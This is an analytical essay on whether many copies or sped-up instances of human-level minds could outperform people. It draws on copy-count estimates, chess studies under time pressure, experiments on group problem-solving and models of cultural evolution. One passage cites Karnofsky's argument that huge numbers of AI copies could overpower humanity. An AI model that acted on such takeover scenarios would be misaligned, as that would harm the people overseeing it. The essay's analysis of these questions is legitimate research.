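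He expected more from experiments in education. A superorganism could teach thousands or millions of copies of the same mind in different ways, test them all, and start the next generation from the best performer. If the scores followed a bell curve, the best of a thousand would score a little over three standard deviations above the average, and the best of a million nearly five. Some of that difference would be luck on the test, and repeated rounds might soon stop producing improvements. Still, this is one way copying could improve each mind as well as increase the number of minds, and after enough successful rounds the members would exceed human level.

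Because a saved state would also preserve motives, the superorganism could test a copy's loyalty thoroughly, run as many workers as it liked from the same state, and delete each one before its values had time to change. Such groups could keep agreements that people find hard to enforce. For example, two rival countries could let joint teams of their copies inspect everything, then restore the inspectors to a state saved before the inspection so that they remembered no secrets. Shulman argued that in an unregulated market even a modest advantage would let superorganisms outbid self-interested emulations for computing power and become the majority.

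Hanson disagreed in *Shulman On Superorgs*. Organisms and human organisations achieve strong loyalty within a body or a team but much less across a species or a nation, which suggests to him that shared values are hard to maintain in large systems. Shared values may not help much either, since people who want exactly the same thing can still coordinate badly. He thought that property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of Shulman's gains with less effort. For example, an em could agree to the terms of a short life before it was created.

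Hanson's most important objection is that copies adapt to their different jobs, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. If the superorganism keeps returning to a single saved state, it has to choose one that is good at everything on average, and that copy may be much worse at each job than a copy that specialised in it. Hanson accepted that all the workers in some range of tasks would probably be copies of one intensively trained em, and that this would help such a clan coordinate a little better, but he saw no reason for the clan to grow until it ran the world. An employer might prefer several clans for a reason familiar from family firms, where relatives trust one another but hiring only relatives often puts the wrong person in the job.

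The merging problem may be less serious for artificial neural networks than for emulations. Genewein and colleagues point out that instances of the same network can average the changes that learning makes to their connections. A thousand instances could then all learn from one another's experience. But averaging works best while the instances are nearly the same, so it doesn't fully answer Hanson's objection about copies that have already diverged.

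### Hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known estimate of how many copies there might be, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He assumed that training the first human-level AI would take 10^30 computing operations and that running it would take 10^14 operations per second. If its developers then used the same amount of computing to run copies, they would get

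$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}}=10^{16}\ \text{seconds}\approx 300\ \text{million years}$$

of work, or about 300 million copies for a year each. That is over a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky thought that the copies could earn money to rent more computers and do research on running more copies per computer, so their numbers might soon reach billions. He wanted to show that AI could overpower humanity without being cleverer than people, but the estimate of numbers doesn't depend on whether the copies are hostile.

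This estimate depends heavily on its two inputs. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" forecast, the source of his figures, has a central estimate about ten times higher for the computation needed to run each copy, which would cut the workforce to about 30 million. At the 10^18 to 10^25 operations per second that Sotala cited for a brain emulation, the same 10^30 operations would provide 32,000 years of work at the low end of the range and 28 hours at the high end. Huge numbers of copies are plausible for a kind of mind that takes a lot of computation to train and little to run, but much less certain for emulations.

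One published critic accepts the arithmetic but doubts that anyone could put so many workers to use within a year. A manager who suddenly received a million new employees would first have to create jobs for them and a hierarchy to supervise them. New product designs would then have to pass through prototypes, factories, customer trials and regulators, and having more designers would not speed up any of these steps. The critic concedes that scientific research may divide into separate pieces that need little management, that more capable AIs could supervise the rest, and that Karnofsky's conclusion about danger doesn't really require so many workers. The objection is still a serious one for estimates of how much useful work the copies would do.

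Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), described a model that could run as millions of instances on the computers used to train it, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The instances could work separately or together, perhaps with some groups trained further for particular tasks. Amodei's figures roughly agree with Karnofsky's if running a mind ten times faster takes ten times the computing power, since 300 million copies at normal speed would then use as much as 30 million at 10x or 3 million at 100x.

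As in Amodei's earlier essay, though, each instance in his "country of geniuses in a datacenter" is more capable than leading scientists. Anything the country achieved would therefore be little evidence of what numbers and speed can do by themselves.

Genewein and colleagues imagine millions or billions of human-level instances running orders of magnitude faster than a person, and find it hard to argue that this wouldn't amount to superintelligence. Their minimum standard for superintelligence works out at about 200,000 person-years of expert effort. In raw hours, a million instances running at 100 times human speed would put in 100 million person-years every year, 500 times that amount.

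Speed might also reduce the waste. In a company of 50,000 people, no chief executive can read every employee's reports, so information passes up through several layers of managers and loses detail at each one. A chief executive who thought 1,000 times faster could read a ten-minute report from every employee in a little over eight hours. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI executive might almost literally talk to everyone, which would allow central planning on a scale that people can't manage.

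The argument is persuasive for problems that more work can solve, but weaker for problems that need an idea this kind of mind can't produce. DeepMind's report treats that limit as a serious possibility. Alexander Lerchner, one of its authors, proposes an *abstraction barrier*, meaning that systems that learn mainly from human writing may recombine human concepts without being able to form new ones. The report gives the example of a modern model trained only on text from before Newton, which it considers unlikely to arrive at general relativity without calculus or the idea of universal gravitation. It still suggests that large collectives might become far more capable than any member, even if individual systems stay near the human level.

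If every copy of a mind is unable to form a concept for the same reason, a billion copies working separately will fail too. The group could succeed only if exchanging ideas produced something that none of the copies could produce alone. Human science is some evidence that this happens, since it took many generations of people to get from counting to calculus. But those people differed from one another and could check their ideas against the physical world. Genewein and colleagues treat it as an open question whether a group of near-identical language models can achieve more than its members could separately.

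### Diversity against ability

The best-known argument for variety is mathematical. Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, simulated people searching for the highest number in a circle of random numbers. Each searcher has their own rule, such as looking 3, then 7, then 12 places ahead, and moves whenever the new number is higher. When no step in the rule helps, the next team member takes over from there. On average, a team of ten randomly chosen searchers found slightly higher numbers than a team of the ten best individual searchers, because the best searchers had similar rules and got stuck in the same places.

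They also proved a theorem to the same effect, though the result follows largely from its assumptions. They assumed that no single searcher always finds the best solution, but that wherever one gets stuck short of it, another in the population can make progress. They also assumed that one type of searcher is the best on average and that the population contains many searchers of each type. If the population is large enough, a team of its top performers will consist entirely of that one type. A large random team will include every type, so by assumption it never gets stuck.

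The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, objected that the theorem is trivial. Its "best" team consists of clones of one searcher, and its random team can't fail because the assumptions guarantee that someone can always improve on a wrong answer. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an employer should prefer a varied group to an able one. The simulation has a related weakness, because a circle of random numbers has no pattern for an expert to learn.

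Thompson's criticism is convincing for human groups, because an employer's ten best candidates are never ten copies of one person. But a laboratory could quite easily run a thousand copies of its best digital mind, which would be the team of clones in the theorem. The modest lesson for such a team is that once the copies are all stuck, a weaker mind that gets stuck somewhere else may contribute more than another copy would. It has to be able to make progress from where they stopped, though, which a much weaker mind usually can't do on a hard technical problem.

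### Whether intelligence was ever individual

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, reject the picture of a single machine that becomes ever more intelligent. They argue that human intelligence is already collective, and that its past leaps came from new forms of social organisation rather than better brains. Language let each generation build on what the last had learned, and writing and law supported institutions that could plan beyond any member's lifetime. In their example, a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand what the accounting system did for the economy, so the system was "functionally more intelligent than he was".

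Evans and colleagues find the same thing inside AI models. They say that the long chains of reasoning some models write before answering contain something like a debate, in which different perspectives question and correct one another. Training that rewarded only correct answers made this behaviour more common. Evans and colleagues expect that a future agent with a hard problem would copy itself, give each copy a different part, and combine the results, and that any copy could do the same.

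If they are right, a single human-level mind is a slightly misleading unit of analysis. A chemist who thinks alone for a century still relies on what thousands of other people discovered, and on the language and habits of argument she learned from them. Someone who grew up without any of this would presumably achieve very little, however fast they thought.

Evans and colleagues give good reasons to think that intelligence has social origins, but it doesn't follow that more powerful minds have to be groups. A person who has learned to argue with others can go on arguing with herself. Their example of debate inside a single model supports Grace's opposing suggestion, that one fast mind could try different approaches in turn. If one system can produce several perspectives that actually correct one another, it may have less need of colleagues. Seeing a model write in several voices doesn't establish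 how different those perspectives are, which is the same problem as finding the value of *r* for a group of copies.

### Group minds and corporations

In 2012 Vinge proposed classifying group minds as if they were new kinds of animals. They could have anything from two members to the whole of humanity, last for seconds or years, pursue narrow or broad goals, and form spontaneously or under someone's direction. He also listed how quickly each could respond to events and change its goals. A large corporation has broad goals, lasts a long time and responds slowly, while a million fast instances could in principle pursue equally broad goals and respond in less than a second.

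Whether corporations already count as superintelligences depends partly on how the word is defined. Sotala reports Bach's 2010 argument that companies, governments and universities are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, so human-level AI would increase their power without changing its nature. Sotala thinks organisations fall well short of what digital minds could do. Organisations can add people but can't make anyone think faster. They also become less efficient as they grow, and small groups inside them can divert them from their original goals.

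A commenter under AI Impacts' article gave a stricter test of superintelligence. An agent is *instrumentally efficient* compared with you if you can never find a better way for it to reach its goals. A modern chess program is efficient compared with a grandmaster, so if it makes a move that looks wrong to him, he should conclude that he has missed something. But outsiders can see a company's mistakes. Its share price often rises when it dismisses a bad chief executive, because investors had known about the mistake for years but had no way to profit from correcting it. The commenter therefore concluded that corporations are not superintelligences.

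The reply on the page was that efficiency is relative. A corporation may look foolish next to a whole market, which combines the knowledge of far more people, and still be hard for one person to outwit. That is fair, but in the share-price example individual investors were right when the company was wrong. The test seems to show that corporations lack the reliable judgement people usually associate with superintelligence. It doesn't show that they aren't superhuman in practice, since a company can build an airliner even if it makes mistakes that any shareholder could point out.

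The example also suggests that copying might cure some of a corporation's faults. A bad chief executive often stays because the employees who know better are afraid for their jobs, or because the directors are his friends. Copies with shared aims and no careers to protect could correct such an error as soon as one of them noticed it. But they would be no better than a human company at correcting an error that none of them could see, and a rival with a different kind of mind might see it at once.

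## Experiments on people working with more time or in groups

Psychologists cannot speed up or copy a person's mind, but for about a century they have given people more time for a problem or asked several people to solve it together. These experiments cover only the low end of the range that matters here, with minutes of extra thought instead of centuries and groups of four instead of thousands.

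### What extra time does for a chess player

Chess is the best-measured case of one person thinking for longer. The rules fix how much time each player gets, and computers now play so much better than people that they can mark every move. Players also have Elo ratings, which run from below 1000 for a beginner to above 2500 for a grandmaster. A player whose rating is *d* points higher than an opponent's should on average win this share of the points, with a draw counting as half:

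$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points is worth 64% of the points, and a lead of 400 is worth 91%.

*The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) examined matches in which Garry Kasparov, the world champion, played four to eight strong opponents at once, with far less time for each move than in a tournament. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (Vidulich and Tsang, 2026) reports that he played at a level of about 2646, compared with his usual 2750. Gobet and Simon called the drop slight, and took it as evidence that a champion's strength comes mainly from recognising familiar patterns, which takes seconds, and less from calculating ahead. Gobet's *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* later included four more matches, which raised the median to 2682. But the middle half of Kasparov's results spanned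 about 200 points, so neither figure is precise.

Other psychologists thought the drop was large. van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, pointed out that losing 100 points would have moved Kasparov from first in the world to about tenth at the time, and to about sixtieth by the time they wrote. They also compared games at different speeds, both on an internet chess server and in world championship matches. If strong players relied mainly on quick recognition, fast games should hurt them less than weak players, and the better player should win at least as reliably. In fact, differences in skill predicted the results less well as time got shorter. They concluded that slow calculation matters at least as much to strong players as to weak ones. (Hurried players also make more random mistakes, which would blur differences in skill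 whatever their source.)

Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, found that players' ranks in blitz tournaments, with five minutes for the whole game, were fairly close to their ranks in slower chess. Blitz results accounted for 64 to 81% of the variation in rank. But everyone could play much worse at blitz and still finish in the same order, so these results don't show how much any one player gains from extra time.

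Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst (2003) tried to measure that gain directly. They took grandmasters' games from six years of a tournament in Monaco, where moves took less than 30 seconds on average, and compared them with slow games between the same players at about three minutes a move. They usually counted a move as a blunder if a computer judged it at least 1.5 pawns worse than the best one available. The players made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in the slow games and 6.85 in the fast ones. In another set of fast games, in which the players couldn't see the board, they made 7.63, which was not reliably more than in the other fast games.

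Chabris and Hearst considered the effect of speed substantial, but Gobet argued that it was small. According to his reply, the players had less than a sixth of the time but made only 36% more blunders, fewer than two extra per 1,000 moves. He thought such a large cut would have done more damage if calculation were the key to chess. His argument depends on the size of the cut, though, and Vidulich and Tsang put the fast games at about a minute a move, which would mean the players still had about a third of the usual time. Gobet is probably right that counting blunders misses the small errors that decide many games between top players.

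Vidulich and Tsang counted small errors too. They compared games by 20 grandmasters in Wijk aan Zee, where the same pairs met once in a slow game, at about three minutes a move, and once in blitz, at 7.5 seconds a move. They measured, in pawns, how much worse each move was than the computer's choice. The average loss was 0.20 pawns per move in the slow games and 0.38 in blitz, and 18 of the 20 players did worse in blitz.

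On these figures, each halving of the time raised the average error by about 15%. In the Monaco figures, blunders rose by about 13% per halving if the time was cut sixfold, and by 22% if it was cut threefold. If playing six opponents left Kasparov a sixth of his usual time for each move, his performance fell by about 26 to 40 rating points per halving.

None of these studies tested whether the same rate holds in the other direction. If it does, a 100x speed-up, which is between six and seven doublings, would add about 175 to 270 points and take Kasparov from 2750 to between 2925 and 3020. The highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, so a world champion with five hours for every move might well be superhuman in practice. The same gain would take a good club player from 1800 to about 2000, well short of a grandmaster.

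Gobet reports an observation by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot that agrees with this. The world champion Max Euwe understood a chess position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes, 180 times as long.

### Time taken and time given

*Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2026) seems to contradict the other studies. Across more than 215,000 moves from professional games, the longer a player spent on a move, the less likely it was to be the best one. In slow games, each extra minute was associated with a 2.3 percentage point lower chance of choosing the move a computer ranked best. The pattern remained after controlling for how much computation the position required and how close the alternatives were.

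Players choose how long to think, however, and they think longest about the positions they find hardest. Worse moves after long thought therefore don't show that thinking longer harms play. Sunde and colleagues also interpret long thought mainly as a sign of difficulty. Among moves that took equally long, players with more time left on the clock did slightly better, by 0.8 percentage points for every extra ten minutes.

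Vidulich and Tsang found a similar pattern in the games of seven world champions. The players usually erred more on slow moves than on quick ones. The exception was just before the deadline at move 40, when players short of time had to move quickly and their errors rose sharply. After the deadline they slowed down again and their errors fell.

Sunde suggests in *Complex decisions* (2026), a press release from his university, LMU Munich, that people who don't grasp a chess position quickly find it difficult to go on calculating. If he is right, extra time would help a mind least on the problems it finds hardest. Collins reports in *Why Do People Make Mistakes in Chess (or Medicine or Driving)?* that one group of researchers found that a position's difficulty can predict errors better than either the player's skill or the time available.

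But people can make progress on hard positions. Vidulich and Tsang describe an experiment by Moxley and colleagues in which players thought aloud for up to five minutes about each position. On the hard ones, both strong and weaker players abandoned their first idea about three times in four, and their final moves were significantly better than the first ones they had thought of.

### Why hours per move cannot stand in for centuries

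All these players had a fixed amount of knowledge during a game. Five hours for a move would let a player search further with that knowledge, while a century would also let her study the game and learn more. Gobet attributes an expert's quick perception to years of practice, so time spent learning before the game may explain much of the difference between Euwe and the amateur after all. We can't tell from games at different speeds whether a club player who gained 200 points from longer moves would gain another thousand from decades of training or stop improving after ten years.

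Chess also measures performance at a familiar task. A player with more time makes fewer mistakes, and the number of mistakes can't fall below zero. This is good evidence that speed makes a mind more reliable, but it is hardly evidence about how likely a mathematician is to think of a new concept.

Correspondence chess gives players days for each move, but its results don't isolate the effect of thinking time. Players can also try out moves on a board and consult books, and in recent decades many have used computers. They also sleep, talk to friends and do other things between moves. A mind running at 100 times human speed would get years of thought with little news from outside, and no experimenter could put a person through that.

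### What to compare a group with

Suppose three people score 40, 60 and 80 on a test when they work alone, and 75 when they work together. The group has scored 15 points above its average member and 5 below its best. An employer who already knew who was best would do better to give her the job alone. Usually nobody knows this in advance, so even a group that only matches its best member has done something useful by recognising that her answers are right.

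Experimenters can compare a group that works together with a *nominal group*, which is the same number of people working separately. They combine the nominal group's results afterwards. If a problem has one right answer, the nominal group gets credit when any member finds it. If the task is to think of ideas, the experimenter adds up the members' ideas and removes duplicates. Because the two groups are the same size, a real group that does better must have gained something from working together.

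The nominal group is the most useful of these baselines for copies of one mind, because no copy is better than the others except by luck, and their owner can always run them separately if talking doesn't help.

### Problems with a right answer

In the 1932 experiment on catching errors, Marjorie Shaw gave people puzzles such as getting three missionaries and three cannibals across a river in a small boat. On her first three puzzles, people working alone succeeded in 5 of 63 attempts, or 8%, and groups of four succeeded in 8 of 15, or 53%. If each person has an 8% chance, at least one of four people working separately should succeed about 28% of the time, so simply having four people try accounts for roughly half of the groups' success rate.

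Irving Lorge and Herbert Solomon made this correction in 1955 and found that, on some of Shaw's puzzles, having more people could by itself explain the groups' advantage. Catching errors probably helped too, but only five groups attempted these puzzles, too few to measure how much.

AI Impacts describes a 1952 experiment by Taylor and Faust with the game Twenty Questions. Pairs and groups of four did better than individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs. Individuals took longer by the clock but used fewer person-hours. AI Impacts also describes a 1938 experiment by Thorndike, in which groups did better than individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them. People can solve a crossword clue by clue and check each answer against the others, whereas someone making one has to fit the whole grid together. The result fits Bostrom's suspicion that groups do badly when every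 part of a task depends on the rest, though it is only one small experiment.

The best evidence that a group can do better than its nominal group comes from Laughlin, Hatch and colleagues (2006), in *Groups Perform Better Than the Best Individuals on Letters-to-Numbers Problems*. They gave 760 students a code in which the letters A to J stood for the digits 0 to 9 in random order, and asked them to work out the whole code in as few turns as possible. On each turn, the solver proposed a sum in letters, such as A + D, and received the answer in letters. The solver then guessed the value of one letter and learned whether the guess was right.

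A good trick is to add all ten letters. The digits 0 to 9 add up to 45, so if the answer is GC, G must be 4 and C 5. A simple sum such as A + D = F reveals much less.

Laughlin and colleagues compared each group with the best of an equal number of individuals working alone. Pairs did about as well as the better of two individuals. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer turns than the best individual and proposed more complicated sums. Working together therefore improved people's methods, beyond the benefit of having more people try. This is probably because members can recognise a good strategy they wouldn't have thought of, and can check one another's arithmetic while using it. But groups of five did no better than groups of three.

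### Producing ideas

Psychologists nearly always found that brainstorming groups produced fewer ideas than nominal groups, in which the same number of people work alone and their ideas are pooled. Alex Osborn, the advertising executive who made brainstorming popular, had claimed that the average person thinks of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. In *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, Diehl and Stroebe (1987) tested three possible reasons for the shortfall: members might leave the work to others, fear criticism, or lose ideas while waiting to speak.

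Waiting to speak mattered most. In one experiment, Diehl and Stroebe put the members of some four-person groups in separate rooms, with lights that showed when someone else was speaking. People who had to wait for the others to finish produced about half as many ideas as people who could speak whenever they liked, even when they couldn't hear the others.

The problem gets worse in larger groups. If speaking time in a one-hour meeting is shared equally, four people can each talk for fifteen minutes, but a hundred people can each talk for only 36 seconds.

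In *Computer Brainstorms*, Dennis and Valacich (1993) found that groups of twelve who typed their ideas and could read one another's produced more distinct ideas than twelve people working separately. Groups of six had no such advantage. People who type can all contribute at once, so the losses in group brainstorming seem to come mostly from taking turns to talk, which digital copies would not need to do. However, the number of ideas doesn't measure their quality, and a group of copies could produce many similar ideas.

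### Simple and complex tasks

The mixed results from different tasks are hard to interpret because a crossword and a brainstorming session differ in many ways. *Task complexity moderates group synergy* (Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues, 2021) therefore used a single kind of task and varied only its complexity. Participants assigned students to rooms to earn as many points as possible. Each student was worth a different number of points in each room, and rules restricted who could live near whom. More students, rooms and rules made the task harder.

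The experimenters first tested 1,200 people individually, then randomly assigned them to work alone or in groups of three. On simple versions of the task, the groups were less efficient than the most efficient of three people working separately. On complex versions, the groups were more efficient than that person and as fast as the fastest of the three. The groups also tried more solutions, and more varied ones.

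Efficiency meant the score divided by the time taken, so a group could win by reaching a good solution quickly. On solution quality alone, the groups beat everyone except the best individuals. A manager who needs a good room plan this afternoon should probably use a group, but one who needs the best possible plan might prefer to have three people work separately and choose the best of their plans.

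The study is good evidence that the same amount of talking can be a waste on an easy task and worthwhile on a hard one. It is weaker evidence about tasks that no individual could do, because one person could do even the most complex version of the task.

### The collective intelligence factor

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this tendency with a single number, the general intelligence factor. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues looked for the same tendency in groups. They gave 699 people, working in groups of two to five, tasks that included visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others.

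To extract a common factor, they used factor analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of scores that best accounts for the correlations between them. In a simple version, suppose that every pair of *k* tasks has the same positive correlation *r*. The first factor then accounts for this share of the total variation:

$$\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}$$

With five tasks and an average correlation of *r* = 0.28, as in the first study, the first factor's share of the variance is 42%, close to the 43% that Woolley and colleagues reported. The share would be 20% even if the five tasks were completely unrelated, and chance correlations in a sample of forty groups would usually make it higher.

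A group's score on this factor was a much better predictor of how well it played draughts against a computer than the average intelligence of its members or the intelligence of its cleverest member. Groups scored higher when their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, when speaking turns were shared more equally, and when the group included more women.

Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The structure of group task performance*, reanalysed these data and data from several later studies. They argued that a single factor explained little of the variation in many of the tasks. They also showed by simulation that a few groups making little effort on any task could create much of the apparent pattern, because low scores on every task produce positive correlations between tasks.

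In *Smart groups of smart people*, Bates and Gupta (2017) reported three new studies with 312 people. The members' individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and neither turn-taking nor the number of women had the expected effect.

Riedl, Kim and colleagues then combined 22 studies, covering 1,356 groups and 5,279 people, in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021). They found good support for a general factor, and reported that how members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did. This is by far the largest body of evidence, but Woolley was one of the researchers, so it isn't an independent check. A general factor of some kind now seems fairly likely, though its relation to individual intelligence is still in dispute.

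One reason for the dispute may be statistical. The average ability of three people chosen at random varies only 58% as much as the ability of individuals, because high and low scorers partly cancel out. Experiments that form groups at random will therefore include few very able or very weak groups, which makes individual ability seem less important than it is. Replacing every member with a better mind would change a group's ability much more than any of these experiments did.

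The collective intelligence factor also measures groups only relative to one another, so a group could rank first among a hundred and still do worse than its best member working alone. If Woolley and colleagues are right, it would be worth choosing copies that cooperate well. But the factor by itself is no reason to expect the group to achieve anything its members couldn't achieve alone.

### From a few strangers to thousands of copies

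Groups in these experiments often stopped improving at two or three members, but on puzzles that one person could nearly solve alone, a fifth member had little left to contribute. A thousandth copy could still contribute to a project that takes thousands of years of work. However, the advantage of groups may not keep growing as tasks get more complex, because a thousand people need some form of organisation, while three can simply talk to each other.

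Strangers working in a group have to find out what the others know, and they often fail. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four to choose the best of three candidates for student president. More than 80% of the groups chose the best candidate when every member had read all the information, but fewer than a quarter did when each member had read only part of it, even though the members together had all the facts. Those groups spent most of the discussion on facts that everyone already knew.

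Copies with a common memory would all have the full information. They would also know how to work with one another from the start, which seems to matter. AI Impacts mentions a 2015 study by McHaney and colleagues in which groups that had worked together before were better at detecting lies than newly formed groups. Earlier studies had found newly formed groups no better at this than individuals. Experiments on strangers may underestimate how well copies could coordinate.

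Sharing a memory could also make the copies' judgement worse. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked people factual questions and let some of them see the others' estimates. Among those who did, the estimates moved closer together without becoming more accurate as a group, and people became more confident. Copies already differ less than strangers do, and they could lose even those differences if each read everything the others wrote.

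An hour in a laboratory is also too short for anyone to specialise, and none of the experiments on small groups found a gain close to the 240-fold increase in Smith's pin factory.

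## The historical record of large populations and research teams

Whole populations have had thousands of years to specialise and to build on what earlier people learned, and modern science employs millions of researchers at once. Their history is the best evidence about the long-term effects of adding human-level minds. But large populations have often also had better land, more trade and more schools, so it is hard to tell how much their size contributed to their progress.

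### The collective brain

A competent engineer today can solve problems that defeated Archimedes because she learned calculus at school, though she is probably no cleverer than he was. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes such differences to what he calls the collective brain. According to *The benefits and costs of agglomeration* (2024), he holds that individuals stay much the same as a population grows, while the body of knowledge they share gets larger. Like Evans and colleagues, he credits accumulated culture with much of what is usually attributed to individual intelligence.

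*Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* (Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger, 2009) describes two ways that having more people could help. A larger population has more potential inventors, and it is less likely to lose a technology because the few people who understood it died or taught it badly.

The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built a model of human history on the first of these. Everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists, so technology improves at a rate proportional to population. Kremer also assumed, following Malthus, that population expands until the available technology can support no more people. Together the two assumptions give

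$$\frac{1}{N}\frac{dN}{dt}=cN$$

where *N* is the population and *c* is a constant. A population twice as large should grow at twice the percentage rate, which is much faster than ordinary exponential growth.

For most of history, world population generally grew faster as it got larger. Kremer estimates that it grew by less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC, by about 0.04% a year from then until the year 1, and by 2% a year in the 1960s. Growth has slowed since then, which Kremer attributes to richer people having fewer children. But anything that made technology improve faster would also have made the population grow faster, so this pattern doesn't prove that the extra people caused the extra inventions.

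Kremer's better evidence comes from regions that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. They had almost no contact for about the next ten thousand years.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 |

By 1500 these regions ranked in the same order for technology as for land area, and so presumably for their initial populations. If size made no difference, the chance of the rankings matching would be 1 in 24. A fifth region, tiny Flinders Island, lost its last inhabitants about 4,000 years after its isolation began, and including it lowers the chance to 1 in 120.

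However, five regions are a small sample, and the calculation accounts only for their differences in size. Jared Diamond argued in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) that Eurasia also had far more plants and animals that people could domesticate.

### How a population could lose a skill

Henrich's *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) concentrates on the second mechanism, loss. When Europeans reached Tasmania, its people had about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. The Tasmanians' ancestors had made bone tools for at least 15,000 years. At one site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools in layers from 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen in layers from 4,000 years ago, and none in layers from a few centuries later.

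Henrich's explanation is that isolation left too few people to learn from. In his model, each learner tries to copy the most skilled person alive. Most fall short, but a few surpass their teacher by luck or experiment, and the best of these becomes the next generation's teacher. The average skill changes in each generation by

$$\Delta \bar z=-\alpha+\beta\,(0.577+\ln N)$$

where *α* is the typical loss in copying, *β* measures how much learners' results vary, and *N* is the number of learners. (The 0.577 comes from the lopsided bell curve that Henrich used for the results.) The skill holds steady when the gains and losses balance, at

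$$N^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-0.577}$$

For a skill with *α*/*β* = 7, this critical number is about 600 people. For a harder skill with *α*/*β* = 10, it is about 12,000. A population of 5,000 would keep improving the first skill and gradually lose the second, even if its members were as clever as their ancestors.

In the model, *N* appears inside a logarithm, so each doubling of the population adds only the same fixed amount to the gain per generation. But once the population passes the critical number, skills steadily accumulate instead of declining, and after enough generations people would have skills that no population below that number could ever reach. Digital copies shouldn't lose skill when passing it on, since they can copy it exactly, but one of them would still need to surpass the teacher for the skill to improve.

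### Fishing tackle and its critics

In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd looked for the same effect by comparing the fishing equipment of ten island societies at about the time Europeans arrived. They chose islands because the sea makes it clearer who belongs to which population. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, they scored a tool's complexity by counting its working parts, so a stick for prying clams off a reef scored one and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever scored sixteen.

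Among the ten societies compared, larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complicated ones. Hawaii, with 275,000 people, had 71 kinds, and Malekula, with 1,100, had 13. Hawaii therefore had five and a half times as many kinds of tools with 250 times as many people. The exact ratio is unreliable because the sample is small and Hawaii was far larger than the rest, but the number of kinds grew much more slowly than population.

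Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) criticised both the theory and the evidence in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They pointed out that the only tools Tasmanians certainly stopped making were bone points, which could be made by breaking a bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians kept making woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder to make. If the problem had been a shortage of skilled teachers, they should have stopped making canoes before bone points.

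They also argued that children in small societies learn mainly from their parents, not from the best craftsman, and that population size makes no difference in a model where people learn only from their parents. They counted eight studies that had tested population against at least one rival explanation. Two of these, including Kline and Boyd's, found that population had an effect. Four of the others linked complex tools only to environmental risk, the danger of going hungry when a food source fails.

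Even the two positive results may have another cause, because larger societies also have more specialists. A full-time blacksmith can learn to make tools that no part-time smith could. This is a serious problem for Henrich's theory about copying errors, but less so for the broader claim that numbers help, because specialisation is one way they could help.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that people typically learn from their parents first and later copy anyone who is clearly better. In Henrich's model, even a small amount of such copying leaves the critical population unchanged and only slows the gains and losses. They also objected that the negative studies reused similar data and counted the wrong people, because the relevant population is everyone who exchanges knowledge. A band of 200 hunters who trade with their neighbours may belong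 to a network of thousands.

That seems right in principle, but it makes the theory hard to refute. Whenever a small group is found to have complex tools, the theory's defenders can suppose that the group had well-connected neighbours. Dwight Read concluded in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* that neither Tasmania nor Oceania supports Henrich's model. But Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) found in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* that population predicted the variety and complexity of tools among 40 farming and herding groups. Mark Collard co-wrote both this paper and the critique. Larger populations often seem to have better tools, but not reliably enough to show that size is the main cause.

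The distinction between the number of people and the number who exchange knowledge applies to copies. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* calculates how far a population's effective size, the number that matters for cultural evolution, can differ from a simple count. The effective size can be much lower when many people learn from one source, so a million copies that all take their ideas from the same original may have a small effective population.

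### Randomly assigned groups

An experimenter can avoid the confounders by choosing the size of each group. In *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity* (2013), Maxime Derex and colleagues had people play a computer game in groups of two, four, eight or sixteen. Everyone first saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a complicated fishing net. A well-made net earned more than an arrowhead, but nets were easier to get wrong. On each later turn, players could see the others' scores and choose whose work to study.

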